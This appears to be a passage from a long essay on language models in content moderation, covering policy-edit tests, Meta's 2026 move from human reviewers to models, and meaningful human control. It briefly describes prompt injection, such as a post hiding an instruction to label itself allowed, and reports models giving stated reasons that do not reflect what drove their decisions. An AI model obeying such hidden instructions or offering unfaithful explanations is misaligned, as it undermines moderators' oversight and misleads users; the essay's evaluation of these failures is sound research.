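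The table shows how many decisions switched when the researchers added a rule. The counts follow from their published percentages.

| Rule added | Posts | Should the decision switch? | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Offensive, first removed | Yes | 118 of 176 (67%) | 153 of 187 (82%) |
| Looser | Hateful, first removed | No | 34 of 146 (23%) | 82 of 149 (55%) |
| Stricter | Offensive, first allowed | Yes | 21 of 24 (88%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |
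| Stricter | Neither, first allowed | No | 37 of 99 (37%) | 37 of 72 (51%) |

Most of the decisions that should have changed did. But under both rules, many decisions that should have stayed the same also changed, much as the edit about medicines caught the charity clinic. Some of these changes may be defensible, because the stricter rule required the model to remove a post when in doubt, and some posts labelled hateful may not have been explicitly dehumanising.

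Barreto and colleagues emphasise inertia, their term for decisions that did not switch, and put it at 49% for Llama under the looser rule. This figure overstates the problem, because 112 of the 183 unchanged decisions concerned hateful posts that the looser rule was also meant to remove. The clearest inertia came in a separate test on health claims, which also showed that the same rule can be effective with one model but not another. Under a rule against claims without mainstream medical support, Llama removed only 17% of the false claims it had first allowed, while Mistral removed 83%.

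Barreto and colleagues also trained Llama on 1,500 examples labelled according to the stricter hate-speech rule. It then wrongly removed 5 of the 99 posts that were neither hateful nor offensive, down from 37, and still removed 19 of the 24 offensive ones. They count this as a loss of control because fewer decisions changed, but it is an improvement by their own labels. It suggests that examples were better than the written rule at showing this small model which posts to remove.

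In a more direct test, *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a rule in a list, deleted only that rule, and asked the model to decide again. A model that relied on the text should then have found the content acceptable. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its decision in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a model specialised for enforcing policies, did so in only 36% of cases, and in the rest it still rejected content that the list no longer prohibited.

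Ordinary accuracy scores can hide a model's failure to apply the written policy, because a model with fixed habits will score well whenever the policy matches them. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) avoids this problem by pairing one image with two policies that require opposite decisions and giving credit only if the model gets both right. A platform could run the same kind of check on every important policy edit before using it.

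### Wording, format and responsibility

Changing how a rule is written can change a model's decisions even if the rule's meaning stays the same. Palla and colleagues, who work at Spotify, had moderators at a large music platform label 2,115 playlist requests from users. They asked GPT-4o-mini to sort requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and no violation, using versions of the policy that differed in style but hardly in meaning. The model was most accurate with the version that used bullet points and sections, and least accurate with the wordiest version. Switching between plain text and data formats such as JSON also affected accuracy.

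Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with more concise phrasing, were almost equally accurate, at 78.90% and 78.97%, but produced different decisions on some of the same requests. If two prompts each get 790 of 1,000 items right, they could disagree on as many as 420 of the 1,000. A team that looked only at accuracy could therefore miss that a change in punctuation had altered the decisions hundreds of users received, even though the rule was the same.

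This makes it harder to say who is responsible for a decision. An engineer who rewords a sentence to improve a score may be changing the policy, and a policy writer needs to know how phrasing affects the model's decisions. A wrong decision may result from the wording, from how the model interprets it, or from both. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change and the reason for it, and testing several wordings of the same policy.

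They also worry that platforms will come to prefer rules that a model can apply easily over rules that suit their users. Some of this pressure existed already, since YouTube's staff used to ask whether thousands of moderators could enforce a proposed rule consistently. But people writing rules for human moderators could at least rely on knowledge they shared with them.

Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, extend the criticism to volunteer-moderated communities. Their paper reports no experiment. They point out that a community's rules are only one layer of a model's instructions, and that the company that built the model can give its own instructions priority. They also argue that volunteers who stop applying their rules will lose the knowledge they need to revise them, and conclude that models should only assist human decisions.

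Written instructions cannot guarantee what either a model or a tired volunteer will do. The loss of expertise is a better reason for caution, because improving the model would not prevent it. Researchers could test whether this loss occurs by comparing how communities with and without such a model revise their rules.

Neumann and colleagues also mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the material that a model is processing. A person giving away antibiotics, for example, might add a line to their post telling the model to label it as allowed. OpenAI tested something similar with user messages designed to make gpt-oss-safeguard print a phrase that its higher-priority instructions forbade. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller 51%, so both sometimes followed the user's instructions over those with higher priority. The test used conversations rather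 than moderated posts, so the figures do not measure how often instructions in a post could override a policy.

### Written instructions compared with examples

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of telling a model what a platform wants. They collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and judged each one themselves under Bluesky's policy. The posts came from four equal groups: a random sample, posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already labelled, unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones, and posts from verified organisations, which were probably harmless.

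In the first condition, a model received about 3,000 words of policy. In the second it received short definitions of the labels and ten past decisions for each, together with ten harmless posts. The researchers scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall into a single number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

On the random sample, Google's Gemini 3.5 scored 0.60 with the written policy and 0.59 with examples. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. It made no false positives in the sample but caught only about one violation in eight.

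The random sample contained only about 27 unsafe posts, so catching one more would raise recall by nearly four percentage points. The posts that resembled moderated ones included roughly 350 unsafe posts, so they are better evidence that the two methods performed about equally. Gemini scored 0.83 on them with the policy and 0.84 with examples. Bluesky's system scored zero on them because the researchers had chosen posts that it had missed.

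Methods with similar F1 scores can also differ in how often they miss violations and how often they flag safe content. With the written policy, the open model Gemma 4 caught 67% of violations in the random sample, and 42% of what it flagged was unsafe. With examples, it caught 92% of violations, but only 31% of what it flagged was unsafe. The effect was like lowering the threshold for flagging content. A platform that switches methods therefore needs to check both kinds of error again.

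When models received only the names and definitions of the labels, they flagged far too many posts. Adding specific rules and exceptions roughly halved the share of posts they flagged and improved F1 by up to 25%. But Llama Guard, a model trained on a fixed list of harms, responded weakly to the policy text. With Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard's F1 on the random sample rose from 0.14 to 0.24, while the general-purpose model it was built on scored 0.44 with the same policy.

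Written instructions were also faster and cheaper to use than examples, because every example adds text and images for the model to process. With examples, Gemma took more than six times as long and Gemini cost nearly three times as much. Even with instructions, Gemini cost up to $49 for the 4,000 posts, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that price, checking the imaginary platform's billion posts would cost about $12 million, which explains why a platform would screen them with a cheaper method first.

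Majumdar and colleagues showed that a good general-purpose model can apply a long policy to real posts without special training. They measured the model against their own judgements, not those of Bluesky's moderators. They did not compare instructions with the older method, in which a classifier learns from thousands of examples, or test the effect of changing the policy.

### When the model changes and the policy does not

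If a platform uses another company's model, its enforcement may change when that company updates the model. To look for such changes, Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked chatbots to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 topics (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9% across the systems tested. OpenAI's GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic, as the company had said it would.

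Other changes were unannounced. GPT-4.1 began refusing substantially more text about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing text about medication abortion in early September. Random variation may explain some of this. Dai and colleagues also measured what chatbots would repeat, not how they applied a platform's policy. But whatever changed those refusals could also change decisions about posts on the same subjects, and the platform's log of its own edits would not record it. To catch such changes, the platform could keep a fixed set of posts with agreed answers, run every new version on them, and record which version made each decision.

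### "Rules by the millions"

*Bending the Rules* (Keydar, Mor and colleagues, 2026) largely rejects the view that a written policy governs decisions directly when a language model reads it as a prompt. Facebook's hate speech policy grew from about 50 words in 2011 to 1,600 by the end of 2024, before Meta cut it to roughly 1,300. It became a set of detailed rules meant to settle most questions in advance. But a language model interprets those rules using patterns from its training, weighing tone, context and associations as it decides each case. The paper describes these patterns as "rules by the millions", tiny rules that nobody wrote and nobody can list.

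A small test of Google's Gemini used a one-sentence definition of hate speech and a familiar antisemitic claim, that nearly every major US television channel is Jewish-owned. Gemini classified the unattributed claim as hate speech. It classified the claim as not hate speech when it was attributed to the *New York Times*, but as hate speech when it was attributed to the political strategist Steve Bannon. The definition did not mention sources, so Gemini had applied a distinction that was not in its instructions.

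Keydar and colleagues call this sensitivity to context systematic, but three answers are too few to show that. Many people would also treat a newspaper differently, since it is more likely to be reporting a claim than spreading it. Human reviewers follow unwritten rules too, as Facebook found when its new reviewers in India began removing pictures of kissing.

The argument about unwritten rules is even weaker when language models are compared with older software, because a conventional classifier has only unwritten rules. A language model does respond to the text of a policy. In the Bluesky study, more detailed policies brought models closer to human judgements, and in Barreto and colleagues' test, the looser rule reversed most of the decisions it was meant to reverse.

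However, those tests also show that patterns the model learned in training still affect its decisions. Deleting a rule did not always reverse the decisions that depended on it, and changing the punctuation sometimes reversed decisions. The model seems to follow the policy most reliably where the text is specific and agrees with what the model has already learned. Where the text is vague, the model relies on its learned patterns, and where the two conflict, either may determine the decision. Policy writers have more control than they had over a classifier, but to find the limits of that control they have to change one detail that the policy treats as irrelevant, such as the name of a source, and see whether the decision changes. Rereading the policy won't reveal those limits.

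### Stated reasons

Unlike most classifiers, a language model can explain each decision in a sentence or two. OpenAI suggests that developers review gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning to understand how it reaches its decisions. But the company warns in its technical report that this reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy the model was given.

In the Gemini test, for example, Keydar and colleagues changed only the attribution, so the attribution must have caused the change in the verdict, unless the answers varied at random. None of the three explanations mentioned the attribution. Gemini's explanation for the *New York Times* version was that the statement made a claim about ownership without expressing hatred. Its explanation for the Bannon version was that the statement promoted an antisemitic trope. Each explanation sounds reasonable by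 itself, but neither accounts for the different verdicts.

Chance and Chang (2026) found a similar gap on a larger scale in *Policy Over Purpose*. They tested eight systems on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups now use with pride or affection. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post. The systems agreed poorly with the majority of these judges, scoring between −0.10 and 0.30 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

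The researchers then added definitions of friendly and derogatory use to the instructions. This brought GPT-4o and Gemma 2 closer to the community's judgements but made Llama 3 worse. The explanations changed more consistently than the decisions. The models began to repeat words from the definitions whichever way they decided, and dropped more specific observations, such as that a word was affectionate. "Reclamatory", a term from the new instructions, became one of the most common distinctive words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that the definitions changed how models justified a decision more than how they made it. Newer models may judge such posts better, but that would not by itself make their explanations more faithful.

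A model's citation of a rule doesn't show that it used the rule to reach its decision. In the Bluesky study, Gemma 4 and the open model Qwen 3.5 cited similar parts of the policy when they agreed and different parts when they disagreed. The citations would look the same whether the models consulted the rules to decide or decided first and then found rules to match. Each model also left about half of the 177 rules uncited, though some of those rules may not have applied to any post in the sample.

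A model's stated reason is therefore not reliable evidence of why it made a decision. Staff can test the reason by deleting the cited rule from the policy, or the cited feature from the post, and running the post again. If the decision stays the same and no other rule covers the post, the stated reason was probably not the real one.

An unreliable reason can still help a user appeal, because it gives them something specific to dispute. But unreliable reasons could also make public records harder to interpret. Most of the statements Brandes examined in the EU's database gave no real explanation. A language model could write a fluent, specific explanation for every statement a platform files. Readers could then no longer rely on empty phrases to spot decisions the platform had failed to explain, and would have to check a sample of decisions to find out whether the explanations were true.

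## Meta's replacement of human reviewers with language models in 2026

In 2026 Meta began handing much of its human reviewers' work to language models. The year before, it had used them for the smaller job of taking posts out of the review queue when a model was highly confident that they broke no rule, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. A mistake at this step left a violation up but did not remove anybody's post. Meta also reported in late 2025 that in one test language models did better than both its older software and its reviewers at spotting accounts that impersonated celebrities.

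### The March announcement

On 19 March Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps "over the next few years" and rely less on outside companies for moderation. In early tests, the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as Meta's review teams, and their error rate was more than 60% lower. They found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and cut user reports about the most impersonated celebrities by more than 80%. They also stopped an account takeover after detecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which a reviewer would probably have thought harmless.

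Another system recognised a fake shop from its combination of a real logo, very low prices and a suspicious web address. When Meta tested the system more broadly, views of advertisements with scams and other serious violations fell by 7%. This result is the least striking but perhaps the most useful, because it measures what users saw. Most of the examples involve fraud or impersonation, which often leave traces that software can check. They are weak evidence of how well the systems handle hate speech or praise for a terrorist group, where the right decision may depend on what the speaker meant.

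Meta would let a model take over only once the model had consistently outperformed current methods. In its longer account, Meta specified that this meant in all of its tests. Staff would compare each model's decisions with those of the company's most experienced reviewers. Each model would also have to meet accuracy benchmarks, which Meta did not publish.

This condition is sensible, but the standard it sets can fall. If Meta cuts its reviewers and gives the rest longer queues, its current methods will get worse, and a model could then outperform them without having improved.

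Meta also reserved some decisions for people. According to the longer account, people would make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and handle reports to law enforcement. In the announcement, Meta promised only that people would "play a key role" in such decisions. That promise is weaker, because an employee who checks a sample of a model's rulings on appeals plays a key role without deciding any particular appeal.

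### Half of the review queue

The *Financial Times* reported that by June, language models had taken over about half of the requests that Meta used to send to human reviewers. Meta planned for them to handle 90% of moderation tasks for certain types of content by the end of the year, according to *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), heise online's summary of that report. The plan covered advertisements as well as users' posts.

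Half of human review is much less than half of all moderation. But it includes items the older software could not settle, so the models were taking over some of the harder decisions.

Some publications misreported the 90% as a share of staff. Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, makes this mistake in the title, and EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* makes it in the text. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) correctly describes it as a share of the review workload for specific formats. The two shares could differ a lot. If the tenth of items left to people are the hard ones, and each takes three times as long as the others did, they account for a quarter of the original reviewing hours, and Meta would still need about 25 of every 100 reviewers for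 those formats.

It is less clear when the models reached half. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* places this in 2025, but in March 2026 Meta was still describing its more advanced systems as an experiment. Either the date is wrong or the figure includes the models' earlier work clearing innocent posts from the queue.

The *Financial Times*' sources said the change would save billions of dollars and help pay for Meta's investments in AI. Meta denied that cost was the reason and said the models did better work. The change could both save money and improve moderation, so the motive doesn't settle whether it was a good one. The year-end target is more worrying. If Meta waits for a model to win every test before switching, it can only predict the date, and a deadline gives managers a reason to accept a doubtful test result. Employees told the newspaper that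 the rollout was too fast and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance, which Meta disputed.

Meta also told staff to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had been using for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark. Good results for Gemini would not show that Muse Spark was ready, so Meta would have to repeat the tests.

### Cuts to contractors and staff

The first people to lose work were employees of outside contractors whose contracts Meta did not renew. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied reviewers. APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026) reports that Meta also cut about 8,000 of its own jobs in May, including some in the integrity teams that deal with abuse.

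The May cuts were part of a company-wide reorganisation called Project OT, under which Meta considered shrinking some teams by up to 60%. InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026), a summary of a Reuters investigation, reports that Meta cut about 10% of its staff in May and had planned a second wave for November. Mark Zuckerberg cancelled preparations for the second wave a few hours before the first began. Employees were in open revolt, partly over software that recorded their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents.

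The agents had also been disappointing. Changes to Meta's internal code rose by 220% in a year, but the number of new or updated features that reached users rose by only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose by 40%. These figures show that Meta's managers had overestimated how soon AI could replace people in work other than moderation, and that measuring AI by its output can overstate how much it achieves. None of the figures concern moderation, and a model that writes software badly may still judge posts well.

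### "Skeleton teams"

On 25 November the *Guardian* published interviews with Meta employees who described what remained as "skeleton teams". One, who called the situation "really a mess", had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Summaries of the article agree that Meta had halved some teams but disagree about the size of other cuts. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, wrote that other teams had two-thirds of their former staff, while bdnews24 (2026), in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences*, reported that they had lost two-thirds.

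The employees said the AI systems handled nuance poorly, especially outside English, and often removed posts that broke no rules. They also said users now found it harder to get a mistake fixed, and that even someone who knew a person at Meta would struggle to reach anyone able to help with a complicated case.

Employees can report reliably on the size of their teams and whether anyone answers requests for help. They are less reliable on how often the models make mistakes, because they mostly see cases that went wrong. Those who fear for their jobs may also judge the models harshly.

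Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times as many per month. But the group can count only the cases it learns about, and the count may have risen because the group became better known. The totals also don't show how many takedowns were mistakes or whether a language model made the decisions.

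### Meta's reply

Meta told the *Guardian* that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations. It added that users could appeal, and rejected any suggestion of political bias.

Meta and its employees could both be right. In the third quarter of 2025, Meta wrongly removed roughly 570,000 items a day. Even if the 13% reduction applied to all these mistakes, almost 500,000 a day would remain for smaller teams to correct.

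"Fewer mistakes" can also mean either fewer wrongful removals or a smaller share of removals that are wrong. If reviewers correctly remove 2,400 posts and wrongly remove 400, a model that finds 10% more violations correctly removes 2,640. If Meta counted wrongful removals, the model makes 348, which is 13% fewer than the reviewers. If Meta measured the share of removals that were wrong, that share falls from 14.3% to 12.4%, and the model makes about 375 wrongful removals, only 6% fewer than the reviewers.

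To judge the claim, outsiders would first need to know how Meta chose the sample. If the models reviewed easier posts than people did, they would make fewer mistakes for that reason alone. Meta could avoid this by giving both the same randomly chosen posts and having experts label them without knowing which decisions came from people and which from models.

The labels on the test posts define what counts as a mistake. Meta trained the models partly on its reviewers' past decisions on appeals. If the labellers shared those reviewers' habits, a model that had learned to copy a common misreading of a rule would be marked correct. It also matters which reviewers the models outperformed, since an outsourced worker with a few seconds for each post is easier to beat than a specialist.

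An average can hide large differences between languages, as in this imaginary test:

| | Reviewers' mistakes | Models' mistakes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 900 | 720 | 20% fewer |
| Other languages | 100 | 150 | 50% more |
| All languages | 1,000 | 870 | 13% fewer |

In this case, Meta could truthfully report 13% fewer mistakes even though service had become much worse for speakers of less common languages. Such a decline would fit its employees' complaint about languages other than English. Meta says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but this doesn't show how accurate the systems are in those languages.

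The average can also hide differences between types of violation. In the March test on sexual solicitation, the models' error rate was more than 60% lower than the reviewers'. If the average improvement is 13%, the models must have done less well on other types, and may have done worse than people on some. The average therefore cannot show that Meta met its own condition of beating current methods in every test.

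The claim also does not separate minor mistakes, such as deleting a joke, from serious ones, such as deleting a warning about an attack. A model could make 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many serious ones. A model's mistakes may also be more alike than those of human reviewers. Ten thousand reviewers will not all misread a new political slogan in the same way, but a single model that misread it would remove it wherever it appeared.

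The figures Meta gave in November match those the *Financial Times* reported in June. They probably come from the same tests, in which case they can't show how the systems performed after Meta extended them to more of the queue.

### The fall in nudity

The best published evidence that language models improved moderation on the live platform is a fall in adult nudity on Facebook, which Meta credited to the models. Nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% in half a year. Because Meta gives ranges, the reduction could be anything from a fifth to just over a third.

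That would be a substantial improvement, and it is plausible, since a model that recognises violations the older software missed should reduce how many of them users see. But Meta had also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in these reports. If the new method labelled fewer borderline pictures as nudity, the reported figure would have fallen even if users saw the same posts.

Meta also did not report how many permitted pictures the models removed. These could have included photographs of breastfeeding or cancer symptoms. Precision across all of Facebook's rules hardly changed, but nudity is such a small part of the total that precision on nudity could have fallen without much effect on the overall figure.

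Over the same months, violent and graphic content on Instagram rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15% of views, and it also rose on Facebook. Meta attributed this to world events. It may be right about both trends, but comparing similar places with and without the new models would provide better evidence than a separate explanation for each change. A gradual rollout would have made that comparison possible.

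### The Oversight Board's confidential access

The Oversight Board's co-chairs responded to the March announcement within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations for users, better moderation in neglected languages and less exposure of reviewers to horrible material. They worried that the models would misunderstand sarcasm, humour and coded language, invent facts, and fail to keep up with a sudden crisis.

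They asked Meta for independent oversight and for regular audits of how the systems perform, with people helping to retrain them. They also asked it to publish the results of its tests and its red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, so that the public could see how the models did in different cultures and conflict zones. If Meta published those results in enough detail, they would supply much of the information missing from the 13% claim.

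In July the Board released a study of ten commercial models from six providers. The models refused an average of 34% of requests for political criticism involving countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% for countries that protect it better, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions*. The study tested what models will write, not which posts they would remove, but it gives Meta a reason to check whether a model that often refuses to criticise a government is also more likely to remove users' criticism of that government.

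On 1 October the Oversight Board announced research on how companies can use language models for moderation while respecting human rights. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's deployment of the new system, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026). It asked the public how language models compare with classifiers and reviewers, when a system should pass a post to a person, how appeals should work, and how outsiders could audit the results. CyberWell (2026), a group that tracks online antisemitism, submitted a comment raising the problem of inconsistent enforcement against widely followed accounts that repeatedly spread hateful content.

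The Board has not yet published its report. Its confidential access should let the Board ask better questions than outsiders can, and early advice could still change the design. But the report will offer guidance to the whole industry rather than a verdict on Meta's error rates, and readers will not be able to check what the Board must keep secret. Meta is also moving quickly. If it keeps to the schedule reported in June, models will do nine-tenths of the review work for some formats by the end of December.

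### The work left to people

People at Meta still write the Community Standards, and nothing in the 2026 reports suggests that a model has taken over that job. But they have less control over how the rules are applied, because replacing Gemini with Muse Spark can change decisions even when the text stays the same.

Meta also says people will train the models and check their performance. This work becomes more important as reviewers leave, because the models learned from reviewers' decisions. When a new slang word for a drug appears, somebody has to recognise it and label examples. Meta said in March that it planned to strengthen its specialised internal team, which could do this if enough of its members knew the relevant languages. If Meta instead uses similar models to make decisions and to label the test samples, both may make the same mistake and the test will not detect it.

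Escalation has probably worsened more. A human reviewer who was unsure about a post could pass it to a specialist, but a model has to flag the posts it is likely to misjudge, and a specialist has to be available to review them. The employees' accounts of disbanded teams suggest that some areas had no specialist available. Meta could report how many posts its models pass to people and how long those posts wait for review, which would be more informative than the size of the remaining teams.

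In March, Meta said that people would make the final decision on appeals against account deletions, but in July *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI. Meta may not have put its promise into practice yet, or a person may decide only the last stage of an appeal, which many users may never reach. For the removal of a single post, Meta promised only that users could appeal, not that a person would read the appeal.

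In the EU, that may not satisfy the Digital Services Act's requirement for supervision by qualified staff. Meta could resolve much of the uncertainty by publishing the share of appeals that human reviewers decided, separately for posts and accounts, and how often those reviewers disagreed with the model.

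## Whether the people who set the policy direct the decisions

A platform's policy staff never see most of the posts that their rules remove. Whether they direct those removals depends on what controlling an automated system requires. That question became urgent in debates about weapons that select their own targets. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over these weapons, but nobody had worked out in detail what that meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for it, tracking and tracing.

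### Control without deciding each case

They adapted a theory by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza about when people are responsible for their own actions. In that theory, the process that leads to an action must respond to reasons and be the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go out and help someone in the street but be unable to act on it. He then lacks the control that would make him responsible for staying indoors.

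Tracking means that a system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them, so it would have acted differently if either had been different. A record of correct answers is not enough to show this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. It gave good results, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

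The tracing condition requires at least one person in the chain of design and use to understand both what the system can do and that others may hold them responsible for its effects. The condition fails if a weapon's programmers know its limits but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

Neither condition requires a person to decide each case. People can give a system their reasons in advance, and they can be responsible for an outcome because of something they did earlier. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving.

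Some critics of autonomous weapons, including Peter Asaro, insisted that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The scholar Roorda replied that commanders could keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deployed the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that people do not have to be close to an attack in time or place to control it. But they doubted that existing procedures were enough, because commanders might not understand the weapons well.

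Having a person review every case doesn't guarantee human control. In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's output, and gives Facebook's outsourced moderators as one example. Signs of quasi-automation include too little time, poor training, missing information and reviewers who hardly ever overrule the machine. A platform that hired thousands more people to work this way would gain little human control.

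### Whose reasons a system should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven did not specify whose reasons matter, but they allowed that a system could track the reasons of designers, legislators or policy-makers instead of its operator's. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) arranged reasons on a scale that runs from immediate intentions, such as a driver's intention to brake now, to plans, such as getting home safely, and then to norms and values. A train passenger carries out a plan to reach a place without choosing the speed or the route. A company or a state can also have plans, so it too can be in control.

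Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on "autopilot" failed to detect a lorry. The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it could not detect the lorry or that he was not ready to take over.

Meta's software hid the #AlAqsa hashtag because it matched an entry on a blocklist, even though the purpose of the rule had nothing to do with mosques. The software had followed its instructions exactly, so checking that software does this is not enough to show that it carries out the policy.

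The people who set a policy can also be wrong about the facts. Veluwenkamp (2022) distinguishes the beliefs and desires that move someone to act from the facts that count in favour of acting. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she wrongly expects rain has a motive but no good reason. Veluwenkamp argues that a system is under meaningful human control only if it tracks good reasons. By that standard, a company that misjudged how people use a word would lack meaningful control over the resulting removals, even if its software applied the rule exactly.

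Veluwenkamp's standard seems too strict as a test of who directs a decision. A government that sets a filter to delete criticism of its leaders directs the deletions, even though it has no good reason for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. Veluwenkamp's standard is more useful for judging whether people have directed a system well.

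Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that people's reasons sometimes don't settle what to do, and that this causes trouble for both tracking and tracing. The choice between two removal thresholds may be an example. Two careful people could agree on how many jokes and how many insults each threshold would remove, and still reasonably prefer different ones. The software cannot derive the threshold from their reasons, so somebody has to choose one for it to track. Without a record of who chose and why, it may be impossible to tell later whether anyone made the choice deliberately.

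### Four tests for a moderation system

Tracking and tracing lead to four questions about a platform:

- When people change the policy, do outcomes change as they intended?
- Does the system respond to the facts that the policy treats as relevant?
- Can someone follow a wrong outcome back to a choice?
- Does someone with the power to change that choice understand it?

People have to measure more than one outcome to tell whether moderation achieves what was intended. *Control-Theoretic Content Moderation* (2026) simulated a platform with targets for harmful content, user activity and engagement. Three of the moderation strategies met the target for harmful content but pushed activity and engagement far from their targets. An observer who measured only harmful content would have thought the platform was under control. The strategy that took the most actions did worse overall than one that took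 fewer.

A wrong outcome can result from choices at several stages. *Allocating Responsibility in Content Moderation* (Mulligan and Bamberger, 2021) divides moderation into defining policies, identifying content they might cover, applying them to specific cases, and resolving those cases. A platform can assign each task to people or to software. The "shaheed" removals resulted from how Meta had defined its policy. The Brazilian breast cancer post was removed because of how software identified nudity, so rewriting the policy would not have helped.

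The people who know about a mistake in a moderation system often lack the authority to correct it. For example, a reviewer may see that a bank of forbidden images contains a mistake but be able to restore only one post at a time, while an executive who could correct the bank has never heard of the mistake. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, argue that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system.

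The table gives the most important result of these tests for each case.

| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| YouTube and Facebook in 2020 | YouTube's removals rose as its managers intended, and so did the mistakes they had expected |
| Arabic and Hebrew | Meta's system responded poorly to differences of language and dialect that affected what posts meant |
| Oversight Board | Outside questions traced several repeated mistakes to choices that Meta could then change |
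| Digital Services Act | Public records leave out the posts and thresholds that outsiders would need to trace a mistake |
| Meta's looser enforcement from 2025 | Removals and reported mistakes fell as intended, but the number of missed violations is unknown |
| Language models given a written policy | Most decisions changed when they should have, but some also changed when they should not have |
| Meta's replacement of reviewers in 2026 | Employees' accounts cast doubt on whether people who understand a mistake can still get it fixed |

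The evidence that managers control moderation is strongest for the total number of removals. In 2020 and again in 2025, managers chose which kind of mistake they preferred, and removals moved in the direction they wanted. The evidence is weaker for particular languages and kinds of post. Managers can therefore direct one part of a platform's moderation closely while having little control over another.

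A policy can be bad even when the people who set it closely direct the decisions made under it. Meta's staff directed the "shaheed" removals more fully than the hiding of #AlAqsa, which nobody in charge had chosen. They had written the "shaheed" rule, knew it caused a great many removals, and could change it.

### Outcomes that nobody foresaw

The hardest objection to policy-level direction is that people direct only what they intend, or at least foresee. Suppose software enforcing the imaginary ban on supplying prescription medicines removes the charity's offer of free inhalers. The policy writer never thought of the charity and would have made an exception if she had. The removal followed from her rule, but that seems too weak a connection to call it her decision. If policy writers direct everything that follows from their rules, we can't distinguish what they chose from what happened by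 accident.

A person can direct a pattern of outcomes without knowing the individual cases. On the imaginary platform with a billion posts, a manager who switches from the stricter threshold to the looser one can expect the software to wrongly remove another 899,100 posts. She cannot name any of them, but each would have stayed up if she had left the threshold alone, and she accepted their removal to catch 200,000 more violations. She therefore directed the increase in wrongful removals. YouTube's managers made the same kind of choice in 2020, with less exact numbers.

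The software would wrongly remove another 99,900 posts at either threshold, so her choice does not explain every mistake on the platform. Those removals depend on the quality of the classifier and on the decision to let it remove posts without review, and other people may have been responsible for both. A user whose post came down because of the new threshold can fairly say that she chose the policy that led to its removal, but she did not consider that user's post herself.

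This reply works only if somebody foresaw the pattern. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, consider cases in which nobody did. They imagine an AI agent that handles correspondence for a woman who leads a research group. It declines some meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. But over a week, the refusals fall mostly on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She cares about her students and would have objected to this pattern, but no single refusal revealed it.

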